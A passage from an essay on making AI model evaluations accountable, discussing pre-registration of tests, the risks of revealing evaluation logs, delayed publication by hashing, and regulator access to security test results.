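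Registering the test in advance would add a promise to report the result. Medical journals have required advance registration of clinical trials since 2005, because companies used to publish successful trials and withhold the others. For an AI evaluation, the entry could name the model, the hash of the test set, the scoring rule, the planned number of runs and the due date for the result. If the developer withdrew after a bad first run, the entry would stay in the registry without a result.

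The entry doesn't have to disclose much about the model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design but lets people check whether two tests used the same version. Registration would not stop a developer from practising on similar questions of its own, but the registered score would still come from a known attempt.

### What a log gives away

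A log of queries can reveal secrets. If a public register showed that an unreleased model had taken a test, competitors would learn that a release was probably near. Eight tests of the model's knowledge of biological weapons within two weeks would suggest that the first had gone badly. In medicine, code that selects women in their thirties in one small town who had a rare operation may reveal whom the researcher is looking for.

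Published code can also contain data by accident. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* requires researchers who use its participants' health data to check new files with a special tool before posting code on GitHub. Offenders risk a permanent ban. UK Biobank also searches major code-sharing sites every day for its participants' data. OpenSAFELY largely avoids this problem because its researchers write their code without seeing real data.

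Delayed publication is often a good compromise. A register could publish only the hash of an entry on the day of the test and the entry itself a year later. Outsiders could count the tests immediately and later check that nobody had rewritten the entries. A regulator could read the entries immediately.

Some security evaluations should probably stay unpublished for longer. The prompts in a test of biological or cyber weapons can contain dangerous information, and a list of those that got past a model's safeguards would help anyone who wants to misuse the model. The score alone can be harmful if it shows criminals which model is worth stealing. Even the record of a test can reveal to a hostile government that its opponents have thought of a particular attack.

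None of these reasons requires hiding the result from everyone outside the two institutions. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep a bad result quiet, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies. Someone who depends on neither side, such as a regulator or a parliamentary committee with security clearance, should therefore see the full record. The public could at least see the totals, so that people know when results are being kept secret. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a notice that a model took 14 security tests and that the results of three are secret.
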